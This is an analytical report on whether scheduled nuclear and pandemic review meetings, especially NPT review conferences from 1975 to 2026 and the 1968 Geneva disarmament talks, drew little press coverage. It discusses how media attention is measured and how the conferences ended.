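# Scheduled nuclear and pandemic review meetings and why they drew little public attention

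## What review meetings are and how attention to them is measured

Governments review the risks of nuclear war and pandemics on a fixed schedule. Every five years, the parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) meet to assess how they have carried it out. Every year, governments send delegations to Geneva to direct the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, and expert boards publish their own assessments. These meetings and reports are scheduled events because their dates are known in advance, unlike those of an accident, an outbreak or an attack. A common complaint is that the press barely covers them. They are usually contrasted with the yearly UN climate conference, which is said to bring a burst of coverage whether or not there has been a flood or a heat wave that month.

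### Four kinds of event

A review conference is a periodic meeting at which the parties to a treaty assess how it has worked. The NPT, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them, and those that have them commit to pursuing disarmament. At its review conference, which lasts about four weeks, the parties try to agree on an outcome document to adopt at the close. Hartwell and Spilman (2026) point out in *The False Binary* that the treaty sets a five-year interval between conferences but does not specify any written result. The custom of seeking one comprehensive text that both reviews the past five years and sets out next steps took hold in 1995. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without such a text, as the United Nations reported in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The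 next one is due in 2031.

A governing assembly is the regular meeting of all member states that directs an international organisation. The World Health Assembly does this for the WHO, and it produces resolutions and decisions. WHO's *World Health Assembly* page lists its main functions as setting the organisation's policies, appointing its Director-General, supervising its finances and approving its programme budget, so pandemic preparedness is one item among many. An Executive Board of 34 technically qualified members settles the agenda each January, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). The Board also recommends draft decisions, which Global Health NOW's *The World Health Assembly* (2022) describes as a way to build agreement before the Assembly opens. Much of the news may therefore be four months old by the time reporters arrive in May, though this is an inference and has not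 been measured.

A monitoring report is a periodic assessment by an expert board with no power to bind governments. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, for example, publishes reports on how ready the world is for health emergencies. These reports contain findings and recommendations that governments do not have to negotiate or adopt.

The annual climate conference is the Conference of the Parties (COP) to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). It produces negotiated decisions and, rarely, a new treaty such as the 2015 Paris Agreement. It has met thirty times since 1995, and Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* lists the next session for November in Antalya, Türkiye. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have held eleven review conferences since 1975. Over a decade, a journalist covering climate policy will see about ten COPs, while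 one covering nuclear policy will see two review conferences.

### The consensus rule

The nuclear and climate conferences both work by consensus, meaning that a meeting adopts a text only if no participating state objects. In a 2002 memorandum reproduced in UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017), the UN's Legal Counsel explained that a state can join a consensus without favouring every part of the text. It can disassociate itself from a paragraph or record its own interpretation, and the consensus holds as long as the state does not formally object or call for a vote. According to The Global Observatory's *Chaos at COP* (2025), delegations at climate talks often let a text they dislike pass in this way because open opposition has serious drawbacks.

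UN bodies normally seek consensus but can vote if they fail to reach it. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how oil-exporting states, principally Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, fought against allowing such votes in the climate talks before the first COP in 1995. The voting rule has remained a draft ever since, so the climate parties decide by consensus by default.

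The NPT parties can vote on matters of substance if they are deadlocked. Under the draft rules for 2026, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the president first defers the vote for 48 hours. A proposal then passes if two-thirds of those voting support it and they include a majority of the participating states. Yet every review conference so far has sought its final text by consensus, as Hartwell and Spilman note.

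The number of objections needed to block consensus depends a good deal on who chairs the meeting. Depledge recounts that opposition from six countries kept the 2009 Copenhagen Accord from formal adoption, but a year later in Cancún the conference president overruled Bolivia. Much of the bargaining also happens in private. Under the United Nations' *Draft rules of procedure* for the 2010 NPT conference, the plenary and the main committees meet in public unless they decide otherwise, and every other organ meets in private. The World Health Assembly also settles some texts in closed drafting groups. Scheduled nuclear and climate meetings both decide by consensus, so consensus alone cannot explain any difference in coverage between them.

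### The claim under test

The claim of neglect has two independent parts. The first is that nuclear and pandemic meetings got little coverage before a crisis made their subject urgent. The second is that climate is different, because its yearly conference reliably raises coverage even without a disaster.

The phrase "before a crisis" matters because a World Health Assembly held in the middle of a pandemic will get attention mostly because of the pandemic. Describing attention as "little" also requires a comparison, such as the same meeting in an earlier year, other subjects in the same week, or the climate conference. Published counts are scarce for nuclear and pandemic meetings, so much of the case that they were neglected rests on participants' complaints or on inference. A complaint is decent evidence that the participant expected more coverage, but poor evidence of how much there was.

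The word "neglect" also tends to refer to a lack of media coverage of the meeting, a lack of coverage of the underlying risk, or a lack of government action. A month of front-page stories about strikes on nuclear sites is heavy coverage of nuclear risk, even if no reporter attends the review conference. A monitoring report can lead the evening news without changing government budgets, and governments can act on a report that almost nobody outside the ministries has read.

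Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2012), in *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, summarise agenda-setting research as showing that, other things equal, the more attention an issue gets relative to others, the more important it seems to the audience. This may in turn influence what governments do, though that link can't be stated much more strongly. Hartwell and Spilman cite practitioners who see little correlation between the texts that NPT conferences agree on and what happens afterwards, and they add that nuclear-armed states have often reinterpreted or disregarded agreed language in later review cycles. Even full coverage of an adopted text would therefore not tell readers whether governments meant to carry it out.

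### Measures of attention

Researchers who work from printed pages can measure column length, the inches or centimetres of type that a newspaper gives to a subject. This method suits older material, such as press coverage of the Geneva disarmament talks of July 1968, and distinguishes a two-line notice from a full page. But column widths and type sizes vary from paper to paper, and an inch on the front page counts the same as an inch on an inside page.

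Digital archives made it easy to count articles that contain chosen words, but the count depends on the search and the sample. Schäfer and colleagues' overview of earlier climate research lists two studies that used almost the same search terms. McComas and Shanahan had 376 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* for 1980 to 1995, while Trumbo had 252 from those two newspapers and three more for 1985 to 1995. McComas and Shanahan's five extra years cannot explain why they had more articles from fewer newspapers, because coverage was very low until 1987. The researchers must have sampled or filtered differently, so the two totals are not comparable measures of attention.

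Article counts also rise when newspapers simply publish more. Take an invented group of newspapers that reports on the same meeting twice, twenty years apart:

| Week of the meeting | Articles on the meeting | All articles published | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 60 | 12,000 | 0.5% |

The number of articles about the meeting has tripled, so an organiser could truthfully announce that coverage was up 200 per cent. But the coverage share, the percentage of all articles that deal with the meeting, has not changed.

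Share is usually the better guide, because attention is relative. Schäfer and colleagues start from the limited "carrying capacity" of the news media. Pages and airtime are finite, so an issue gets room at the expense of other issues. But share also depends on how much is published in total. If the invented newspapers began to post every recipe and football result online, the share of every other subject would fall although nobody had lost interest in anything. A fifty-word brief also counts as much as a long investigation.

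Search interest measures public curiosity rather than press coverage. Google's index, the usual source, scales each series so that its highest point in the chosen period equals 100. Two terms charted separately can therefore both reach 100 even if one has a thousand times as many searches. Abbreviations can also be ambiguous; NPT, for example, is also a standard for pipe threads. The number of results a search engine reports for a phrase is a rough estimate that mixes news with official pages, duplicates and texts from years after the event, so it does not measure press coverage either.

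None of these figures separates the meeting from whatever else was going on that week. For that, researchers use a regression, as in a study of climate coverage in nine German newspapers. In outline, the model splits each newspaper's weekly coverage share into parts:

*share = the newspaper's usual level + the level of that year + b₀ (if the event starts this week) + b₁ (if it started last week) + … + other known influences + chance*

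The terms b₀, b₁ and so on are the coverage effect, which is the change in coverage share attributed to the event after allowing for the other influences. Their sum is the effect over several weeks.

Such an estimate is the strongest evidence available, but it can still mislead. If a subject normally appears in 0.5 per cent of articles and a meeting adds 0.5 percentage points, coverage has doubled, but 99 articles in 100 are still about something else. The method also needs many repetitions of an event. The NPT has had only eleven review conferences in half a century, so one held during a war could dominate the average. The World Health Assembly meets often enough, but always at the same time of year. The sessions from 2022 to 2026 listed on PAHO's *World Health Assembly (WHA)* page all opened between 18 and 27 May. A model that does not adjust for the season would count the effects of anything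 else that tends to happen in late May as effects of the Assembly. Finally, an average effect does not show issue salience, which is how prominent a subject already is in news and politics before the event.

### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public attention to an issue rises and falls is the issue-attention cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs (1972) drew from American domestic politics in *Up and down with ecology*. He described five stages. In the first, a bad condition alarms some experts but not the public. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, who are also euphorically confident that society can soon fix the problem. In the third, people gradually realise what a real solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from things as they are. In the fourth, they become discouraged, threatened or bored and lose interest, and by then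 a newer issue has usually entered the second stage. In the fifth, the old problem, still largely unsolved, passes into a "twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Downs observed that institutions founded during the burst of interest almost always outlast it. A schedule of review meetings can be one of these institutions. If so, a meeting held decades after the alarm should draw little notice in an ordinary year, and more when a new event has revived the subject. Some attention should remain, though, because Downs thought that problems that had been through the cycle almost always received more attention on average than problems the public had never discovered.

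It is less clear whether a scheduled meeting can itself be the fresh event. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), wrote that journalists move on unless new events keep drawing them back. A conference is an event, but it may only gather what little interest remains. In an April newspaper column, the environmental writer Donella Meadows (1995) complained that journalists had come to discuss the environment "only on one obligatory day per year", Earth Day.

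Downs did not design his issue-attention cycle to explain attention to these meetings. Gupta (2015), in *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"*, notes its focus on domestic policy, and Downs limited it to problems that generally share certain features, including that a minority suffers far more than the majority. That feature fits a pandemic threat between outbreaks fairly well but hardly fits nuclear war. The cycle also does not explain why a thirtieth annual climate conference about an old problem should draw more coverage than the early ones did.

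## The Geneva disarmament talks of July 1968 in sixteen newspapers

*The ENDC and the press* (Gould, 1969) is one of the few counts of press coverage of a nuclear meeting. It compares what sixteen newspapers printed about a fortnight of disarmament talks in Geneva with what the delegates said there. Loyal Gould taught journalism at Ohio State University and had been a foreign correspondent in Geneva. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which published the study, chose these talks because the UN kept a verbatim record of them. Most international events have no such record, so a researcher cannot tell what reporters left out.

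The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) had met in Geneva since March 1962. Western states held five of its seats, Eastern states held five, and countries outside both blocs held eight, though France refused to take its seat. The committee negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1965 and 1968. Kimball recounts in *The NPT at 50* (2018) that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the committee in August 1967, that the UN General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, and that the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

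The delegates had just finished their main job when they returned on 16 July. They met on 16, 18, 23 and 25 July, for a little over four hours in total, mostly to propose what the committee should take up next. The American and Swedish delegates ranked a limit on long-range missiles first, but Washington and Moscow meant to settle that between themselves. This was a working committee, not a review conference, but its meetings were scheduled events on nuclear risk, held while the treaty was fresh news.

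### How much the papers printed

Gould planned to use one prestige paper and one popular paper from each country, but technical reasons ruled out three, including the *New York Daily News*, leaving sixteen papers from ten countries. He measured, in column centimetres, every article on disarmament they published from 12 to 26 July. For articles in Japanese and Chinese characters, he counted the words of an English translation and converted them at 7 centimetres per 100 words.

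| Newspaper | Country | Disarmament, all sources (cm) | From Geneva (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asahi* | Japan | 298 | 51 |
| *Yomiuri* (English edition) | Japan | 219 | 59 |
| *O Estado de São Paulo* | Brazil | 172 | 172 |
| *The Times* | UK | 137 | 72 |
| *New York Times* | US | 127 | 127 |
| *Aftonbladet* | Sweden | 91 | 31 |
| *People's Daily* | China | 79 | 0 |
| *Pravda* | Soviet Union | 61 | 61 |
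| *The Hindu* | India | 53 | 34 |
| *Daily Mirror* | UK | 52 | 30 |
| *Rudé právo* | Czechoslovakia | 50 | 50 |
| *Dagens Nyheter* | Sweden | 39 | 39 |
| *Le Monde* | France | 11 | 11 |
| *France-Soir* | France | 11 | 4 |
| *Indian Express* | India | 0 | 0 |
| *Večerní Praha* | Czechoslovakia | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,400** | **741** |

The 741 centimetres of Geneva coverage, spread over sixteen papers and fifteen dates, average about 3 centimetres per paper per day. At Gould's conversion rate that is about 44 words, enough for two sentences. *Dagens Nyheter* printed an item of this size on 17 July, in the "In Brief" column on page 4, about a message from President Johnson to the committee. The average probably overstates the coverage slightly, since the three missing papers were popular ones and the popular papers in the sample mostly gave the committee little room.

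Coverage was uneven, and no paper ran two sentences every day. On 17 July, the morning after the opening session, the sixteen papers together printed 268 centimetres of coverage from Geneva, and the *New York Times* started its story on the front page. The full text of Johnson's message in *O Estado* made up nearly a quarter of that total. On five of the fifteen dates, none of the papers carried anything from Geneva. One was 12 July, when the American and Soviet chief delegates flew in. The other four were 20 to 23 July, after the papers had finished with the second session and before they could report the third.

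The four days that followed a session account for 545 of the 741 centimetres, or about 136 centimetres a day across the group, against 18 on the other eleven days. Each meeting therefore made news for about a morning. This looks like a coverage effect, but Gould recorded neither the papers' total space nor a comparable fortnight without meetings, so the figures can't strictly establish an effect or give a coverage share.

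There is also no figure for another subject to compare with the 3 centimetres a day. Gould thought the papers had given the talks a fair amount of space, considering that the world's main story that month was Czechoslovakia, whose reforming government was under heavy Soviet pressure and would be invaded in August. The study's sharper criticism is of how the papers used that space.

### Closed doors and one good press officer

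Before the committee first met in 1962, the diplomats made gentlemen's agreements to keep journalists out of the sessions and to talk to reporters only about their own delegations. According to Gould, they feared that publicity would slow the negotiations or damage their countries' interests, and they suspected that rivals would misrepresent what they had said. The committee had no spokesman. The diplomats agreed to publish full transcripts, but only after each delegation had had a chance to correct its own words, which took two or three weeks.

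The case for privacy is weak for these sessions, though reasonable where delegates are really bargaining. The sessions consisted almost entirely of prepared speeches, and several delegations gave theirs to reporters before the speaker had finished. Closing the formal sessions did not satisfy the wish for privacy either. In September 1969, SIPRI's director, Robert Neild, noted that the committee was holding more and more informal meetings with no record at all.

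What a reporter could learn depended on the delegation. Five delegations (the American, British, Canadian, Romanian and Swedish) regularly brought enough copies of their speeches for everyone. When the Soviet delegation gave out texts, it typically had five for about forty journalists. On 16 July, while the opening session was still under way, a Soviet diplomat came out and held a briefing without copies, answering each question by reading the relevant passage of the speech aloud again. On 23 July the Bulgarian delegation offered three paragraphs, in French, from a 27-paragraph speech, and the Czechoslovak delegation offered nothing.

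The American press officer filled much of the gap. He was the only full-time professional left, as the other delegations had let theirs go over the years. He briefed after most sessions, was available at almost any hour, and described what other delegations had said as well as his own, which breached the second agreement. Some delegations complained about this to the UN secretariat, while others asked him to mention them. Gould found no correspondent, including those from Eastern Europe, who thought the press officer had ever lied to them. The arrangement worked tolerably because he was good at the job, but his successor might not be.

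The number of accredited journalists overstated the strength of the press corps. Of 115 people accredited through the correspondents' association, 40 to 50 were stringers, freelances paid by the article or on a small retainer. Others seemed to do little journalism and kept their accreditation for the residence permit and the tax advantages. Stringers wrote the Geneva stories in the *New York Times*, *The Times* and the *Daily Mirror*. One well-known American staff correspondent spent the session travelling in the Middle East.

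Newspaper staff correspondents generally wanted the meetings open to reporters, but news agency staff and most stringers preferred to rely on the American because that left them time for other stories in the building.

### What readers learned about the disputes

After Gould went home, Randall Forsberg and other SIPRI staff added a quantitative appendix to his study. They took one paper from each country, broke the first seven speeches into 84 points, and checked which points each paper had reported. Of the 84 points, 35 were major proposals, such as a ban on underground nuclear tests, 35 were qualifications or objections, which showed where governments differed, and 14 were expressions of support. The *People's Daily* had denounced American and Soviet collusion on disarmament in general but had not covered the committee, so nine papers remained.

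Of the 35 qualifications and objections, 17 appeared in none of the nine papers and 16 more in only one or two. Based on the appendix's totals, the average paper reported about three in ten of the major proposals and about one in ten of the qualifications. A reader could learn, for instance, that several governments wanted to discuss a test ban without learning about the main obstacle to one, their disagreement over whether foreign inspectors should be allowed to visit a suspected test site.

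The papers reported more qualifications about the seabed than about any other subject, but they barely conveyed the dispute over it. The United States wanted to stop countries from placing weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor. The Soviet Union wanted the ocean floor used only for peaceful purposes, which would also have excluded conventional weapons. Only the *New York Times* printed the key phrase of each position, and it described the Soviet one as the "same concern in a more broadly worded proposal".

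The papers also favoured their own side. The first two columns of figures below show the share of its space on the seven speeches that each paper gave to its own country's delegate, and the average share the other eight papers gave him. The last two columns exclude that delegate. They show the share of each paper's remaining space that went to his allies, and the average for the five papers from non-aligned or non-participating countries.

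| Newspaper | Own delegate | Same delegate in the other eight papers | Allied delegates | Same allies in the five comparison papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 27% | 18% | 56% | 20% |
| *The Times* | 74% | 11% | 76% | 33% |
| *Pravda* | 42% | 15% | 65% | 24% |
| *Rudé právo* | 0% | 12% | 22% | 25% |
| *Dagens Nyheter* | 35% | 13% | – | – |

Some of these percentages rest on very little text. *The Times* devoted 63 lines to the seven speeches, so after subtracting the British delegate's share, the 76 per cent for Britain's allies is about a dozen lines. *Rudé právo*, the Czechoslovak party daily, breaks the pattern because it published no article on the session at which its own delegate spoke. The SIPRI staff avoided calling all of this bias in a bad sense, since it is a newspaper's job to tell people what their government is proposing in their name. But readers of most of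 these papers would have learned little about what the other side had offered. *O Estado* did best, reporting something from all seven speeches, although it twice swapped the American and Soviet positions.

### Did the closed doors cause the thin reporting?

In his preface to the study, Neild called the press arrangements unusually bad and thought it "very likely" that they contributed to the patchy reporting, but he wrote that nobody could demonstrate the connection conclusively. He seems right about that, and if anything, the details in the study make the case for a connection slightly weaker than he allowed.

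Some of the evidence supports him. The Canadian, Bulgarian and Czechoslovak speeches had the least coverage, measured by how often papers picked up their points, and were the only three on which no national spokesman commented. Two of them also lacked a full text. American proposals, which had the best press officer, got the most coverage. Each appeared in an average of 4.7 of the nine papers, compared with 3.6 for a Soviet proposal and 2.2 for a British one. But a superpower could expect to come first anyway. The Soviet speech was widely reported even though reporters had no copies of it, probably because Moscow had published its plan two weeks earlier. Canada gave out plenty of copies, but this made little difference to its coverage.

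The last session, on 25 July, is the hardest to explain with the theory. The only speaker was the chief American delegate, William Foster, who discussed using nuclear explosions for civil engineering and other peaceful purposes. Every reporter could have the full text, and the press officer pointed out the important passages, but only two of the nine papers covered the speech. The British speech of 16 July had a similar result. Its author supplied the text and held a briefing, and the Americans gave up their usual briefing so as not to compete with his, yet most of his detailed positions appeared nowhere. Reporters had the qualifications in these speeches, but they or their editors did not use them. The SIPRI staff suspected that one reason was that readers would have to know a lot about seismology or the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons to follow them.

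Gould also cites a 1964 study of the same committee by Derrick Sington, in which four leading American newspapers gave large coverage to concessions by both superpowers, even though those meetings were also closed. The comparison is loose, because more delegations employed press officers in those years, but it suggests that reporters could get a dramatic story from closed meetings when there was one, while the July 1968 meetings consisted mostly of speeches about the agenda.

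The crisis in Czechoslovakia took up foreign news space that disarmament might otherwise have had, though nobody can say how much. It also brought the committee some attention. Gould doubted that the Czechoslovak delegate would have had nearly so much press in a quieter month, and *Le Monde*'s only article from the talks was about the delegate's support for the Soviet plan.

Comparing the stories correspondents filed with those that appeared would show where coverage was lost. Gould asked for copies of the filed versions but did not get them. He could see that the news agencies had given the talks considerable attention, which suggests that at least part of the loss occurred in newspaper offices far from Geneva. He still recommended opening the meetings, appointing an official press officer, or both, mainly to keep one delegation from controlling the supply of information. He doubted that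 open meetings would greatly change the quality of the reporting, because many journalists would go on using ready-made material. In 1978 the United Nations General Assembly welcomed an agreement that a successor committee would open its plenary meetings to the public unless it decided otherwise. A second count of the same newspapers after that change would have been a fair test of his prediction.

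The Japanese papers are the best evidence that interest at home mattered at least as much as access to the talks. Japan did not join the committee until a year later, according to the United Nations record. Yet *Asahi* and *Yomiuri* printed 37 per cent of all the disarmament coverage in the sixteen papers, though only 15 per cent of the coverage from Geneva. Most of what they published did not require access to the talks. *Asahi* marked the opening of the session with a two-part series on the history and prospects of disarmament, 180 centimetres long, which set out American and Soviet differences in more detail than any other paper did, but it ran no report on the opening session itself.

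Japanese correspondents told Gould that their papers printed everything they sent on disarmament, and that they would cable 4,000 to 5,000 words for an important story. *Asahi*'s coverage from Geneva that fortnight, including agency reports, comes to about 730 words in English. Either its correspondent found little worth cabling, or editors in Tokyo were cutting more than the correspondents believed.

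## The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences from 1975 to 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Geneva committee had just finished negotiating in July 1968, set its own schedule for review conferences. The decisions of the eleven conferences are fairly easy to establish, but the evidence on who wrote about them consists mostly of complaints and scattered news reports.

### The bargain and how the parties review it

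The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other parties agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament, and the others were guaranteed the right to develop nuclear energy. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. Article VI, the disarmament clause, obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith but sets no deadline, and most disputes at review conferences are about whether the five have kept their promise. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that the Russian and American arsenals have had no agreed limits since New START expired in February 2026, for the first time since 1972.

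The pandemic delayed the tenth of the five-yearly conferences from 2020 to August 2022, and the parties then shortened the next cycle so that the eleventh could meet in 2026, according to the United Nations. Preparatory committees meet in the years between conferences. For the 2031 conference, they will meet in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030. They are supposed to settle preliminary matters, but the last one before the 2026 conference ended on 9 May 2025 without agreeing even on an agenda, according to *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025).

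The conference opens with several days of speeches by ministers and ambassadors. Committees on disarmament, non-proliferation and nuclear energy then produce texts that feed into one draft outcome document. Towards the end, the real bargaining often moves outside the conference venue. In the last week of the 2015 conference, about twenty delegations negotiated off-site behind closed doors, a practice that SIPRI's account calls undemocratic. On the final day, governments decide what they can accept, and very little happens in the hall until the president returns with an answer. A reporter who attends for all four weeks can therefore expect most of the news at the start and the finish.

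### The results of eleven conferences

The first four conferences met in Geneva and the rest in New York.

| Year | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | May | Declaration agreed |
| 1980 | August–September | No agreed declaration |
| 1985 | August–September | Declaration agreed, with opposing views on a nuclear test ban written into it |
| 1990 | August–September | No agreed declaration |
| 1995 | April–May | Treaty extended indefinitely, but no agreed review declaration |
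| 2000 | April–May | Final document with "13 steps" on disarmament |
| 2005 | May | No agreed substantive document |
| 2010 | 3–28 May | Final document with a 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | 27 April–22 May | No agreed document (dispute over the Middle East) |
| 2022 | 1–26 August | No agreed document (dispute over Ukraine) |
| 2026 | 27 April–22 May | No agreed document (the president did not put the text forward) |

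Published counts of failed review conferences differ mainly because of the 1995 conference. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to prolong it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and passed a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference was also supposed to review the previous five years, but the parties could not agree on a declaration for that review.

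*Will the NPT Review End Successfully?*, an article from PassBlue, an independent news site that covers the UN, counts six of the ten conferences before 2026 as ending without a consensus document. That figure is right only if 1995 is one of the six. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, groups 1995 with 2000 and 2010 as conferences whose consensus decisions the 2026 text would have reaffirmed. Adding 2026 brings the total to seven failures out of eleven, or six if 1995 is not counted as a failure. Seven is the better number for measuring how often the parties agree on a review, but it is misleading as a measure of how often a conference produced something worth reporting, since the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent was probably the biggest that any of the eleven made.

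The conferences described as failures also ended in quite different ways. In 2015 the United States, supported by the United Kingdom and Canada, objected to the Middle East text. *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2015) records that this surprised some delegations, because disarmament had dominated the four weeks and little had leaked out about the Middle East talks. In 2022 Russia alone refused a text that referred to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops occupied. *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2022) accepts that account but calls it incomplete, because the parties had been deeply divided from the beginning.

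The 2010 conference produced the first substantive document in a decade. In *Evaluating the 2010 NPT Review Conference*, Dhanapala judged the meeting a qualified success whose value would depend on whether governments kept the commitments they made there.

### Four weeks in 2026

The 2026 conference met during a conflict over Iran's nuclear program, which the treaty regulates. American aircraft had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire was in place by the time delegates met, but the American blockade of Iranian shipping continued, and Iran had not let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites.

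The first clash came 32 minutes into the opening session on 27 April. The conference had to elect 34 vice-presidents, whose role is largely ceremonial. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 121 mainly developing countries, had nominated Iran. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, called the choice "beyond shameful", and Australia and the United Arab Emirates backed him. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, rejected the accusations and objected to the United States holding the same post. Russia's delegate complained that the meeting was already becoming political.

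Vietnam's UN ambassador, Do Hung Viet, presided. He circulated a first draft of the outcome document unusually early, to leave more time for negotiation. The 13-page draft covered at length the IAEA's findings against Iran and the attacks on Iranian facilities. It also criticised the growth and modernisation of nuclear arsenals, raised the idea of a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and called for a successor to New START.

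Very little of that survived. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove anything that would have committed them to specific steps. The United States also tried to remove the passage supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests, but other states kept it in. The president's last draft left out a passage on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, although a specialist quoted by PassBlue had thought agreement on it was possible because the wording was so broad.

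Viet issued that draft at midnight, as the last day began. He counted it as the fourth version, while Flatoff and Kimball call it the fifth, probably because they include the initial text along with four revisions. It was down to seven or eight pages. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of that day, lists what had gone since the previous draft:

- a paragraph on nuclear sharing, the stationing of one country's weapons on an ally's territory
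- a paragraph on removing nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula
- the IAEA's five principles for keeping the Zaporizhzhia plant safe

The draft also weakened a plan to require the five to present reports on their own conduct in an open discussion at every review. Under the draft, they would have presented them only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary", an undefined term that Elbahtimy took to mean a session without civil society or international organisations. Reporters would presumably have been excluded too.

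One paragraph was still in brackets, meaning delegates had not agreed on it. It expressed concern about breaches of inspection agreements in general and added that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping a reference that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

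In the morning, the delegates settled the dates of the next cycle and rejected a late Dutch proposal to hold the next conference a year earlier, in 2030. They then waited until about five in the afternoon. Viet could have put the text to the conference and made either the Americans or the Iranians, depending on the final wording, object openly. He chose not to, saying he had wanted to stay neutral, and told reporters afterwards that nobody had blocked consensus because there had been none to block. With Japan's support, the United States tried to have the seven paragraphs on improving the review process adopted as a separate decision, but Russia and China opposed splitting the package.

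The United States and Iran then blamed each other for wrecking the conference. The American delegate said he had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held everyone hostage. Iran's mission blamed "obstructionism" by the United States and its allies, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti's *Почему США, Россия и другие не договорились на конференции по ядерному оружию* (2026).

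Specialists disagree about how much the Iran sentence mattered. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional issue deadlocked the conference, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts as much weight on the five powers' resistance to serious talk about disarmament, and argues that, unlike in 2022, several countries were prepared to block agreement. Elbahtimy's account fits the second view a little better. The Iran paragraph was the main source of friction at the end, but he thought that other unresolved differences could also have stopped the text from passing, and that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether it did.

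### What the complaints of silence rest on

The idea that the world stopped paying attention to nuclear treaties goes back at least to the 1990s. The Los Angeles Times' *Once Explosive, Arms Control Is No Longer a Hot Issue*, from December 1996, reported that public interest had waned with the end of the Cold War. An unnamed official placed arms control on the Clinton administration's worry list "somewhere between the strength of the Mexican peso and the fight against drugs". The article also noted that *Congressional Quarterly*'s profiles of 15 new senators did not mention arms control or disarmament. It is useful evidence that the issue was a low priority in Washington, but the remark about the profiles is the closest it comes to a count. It gives no figures for press coverage and does not mention the review conferences, although the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made it permanent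 only the year before.

The 2010 conference did make the national press. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *TIME* and the *Washington Times* all ran articles around its close. The *New York Times* headline was about 189 nations reaffirming the goal of a ban on nuclear weapons, and *TIME* emphasised the "surprising consensus". The list comes from Middlebury's *Treaty Conference Close Sees NY Times, Washington Post Quoting CNS Experts*, a notice in which the institute's press office collected articles quoting its own experts. Four outlets is therefore a minimum for 2010 and can't serve as a baseline for other years.

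Most of the complaints concern the 2015 conference, and the most frequent complainant is David Lowry, a former director of the European Proliferation Information Centre. On the opening day, Lowry (2015) attacked the "trivializing British media" for ignoring the conference during an election campaign in which Britain's own nuclear weapons were an issue. Three and a half weeks later, he wrote in *Pressing ahead with Trident, only the UK hasn't noticed* that it had received "minimal media coverage". He used the same phrase in *Nuclear powers sanctioned*, published in the *Morning Star*, a left-wing daily, on the day the conference ended. All three complaints therefore come from the same person and are about the British press.

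Hahn (2015), a documentary filmmaker who attended all four weeks, also described the conference as "virtually unnoticed in the press" in *When discussing nuclear disarmament, progress remains elusive at UN*. ZNetwork's *No progress on nuclear weapons control as planned* describes the coverage as scarce and mostly unenlightening, but it quotes the *Washington Post*'s summary of the outcome, so at least one large American newspaper reported it. Kumar (2015), in *The discreet silence on the NPT*, found "no hype or happening", in contrast to 2010. He was writing eight weeks before the conference began, however, and was referring to governments, specialists and campaigners. His article is decent evidence that expectations were low, but it isn't evidence of what newspapers printed in May.

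John Hallam, a campaigner who organised an event at the 2022 conference, wrote in *Another View of the NPT Review Conference* that anyone looking for the conference in the mainstream media would have seen "little trace of it" (Hallam, 2022). He also described how the meeting had become harder for campaigners to follow. They used to sit next to the diplomats but now sat four floors above them, and a run of morning briefings by governments had shrunk to one. Reporters may have had better access, but many of them rely on campaigners to tell them what is going on.

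None of these people appears to have measured the coverage. Still, several people with different jobs formed the same impression of 2015, and nobody seems to have argued publicly that the conference got plenty of attention. Their complaints make it likely that coverage was light in the English-language press they read, but don't show whether it was lighter than in 2005 or than for other UN meetings of the same length.

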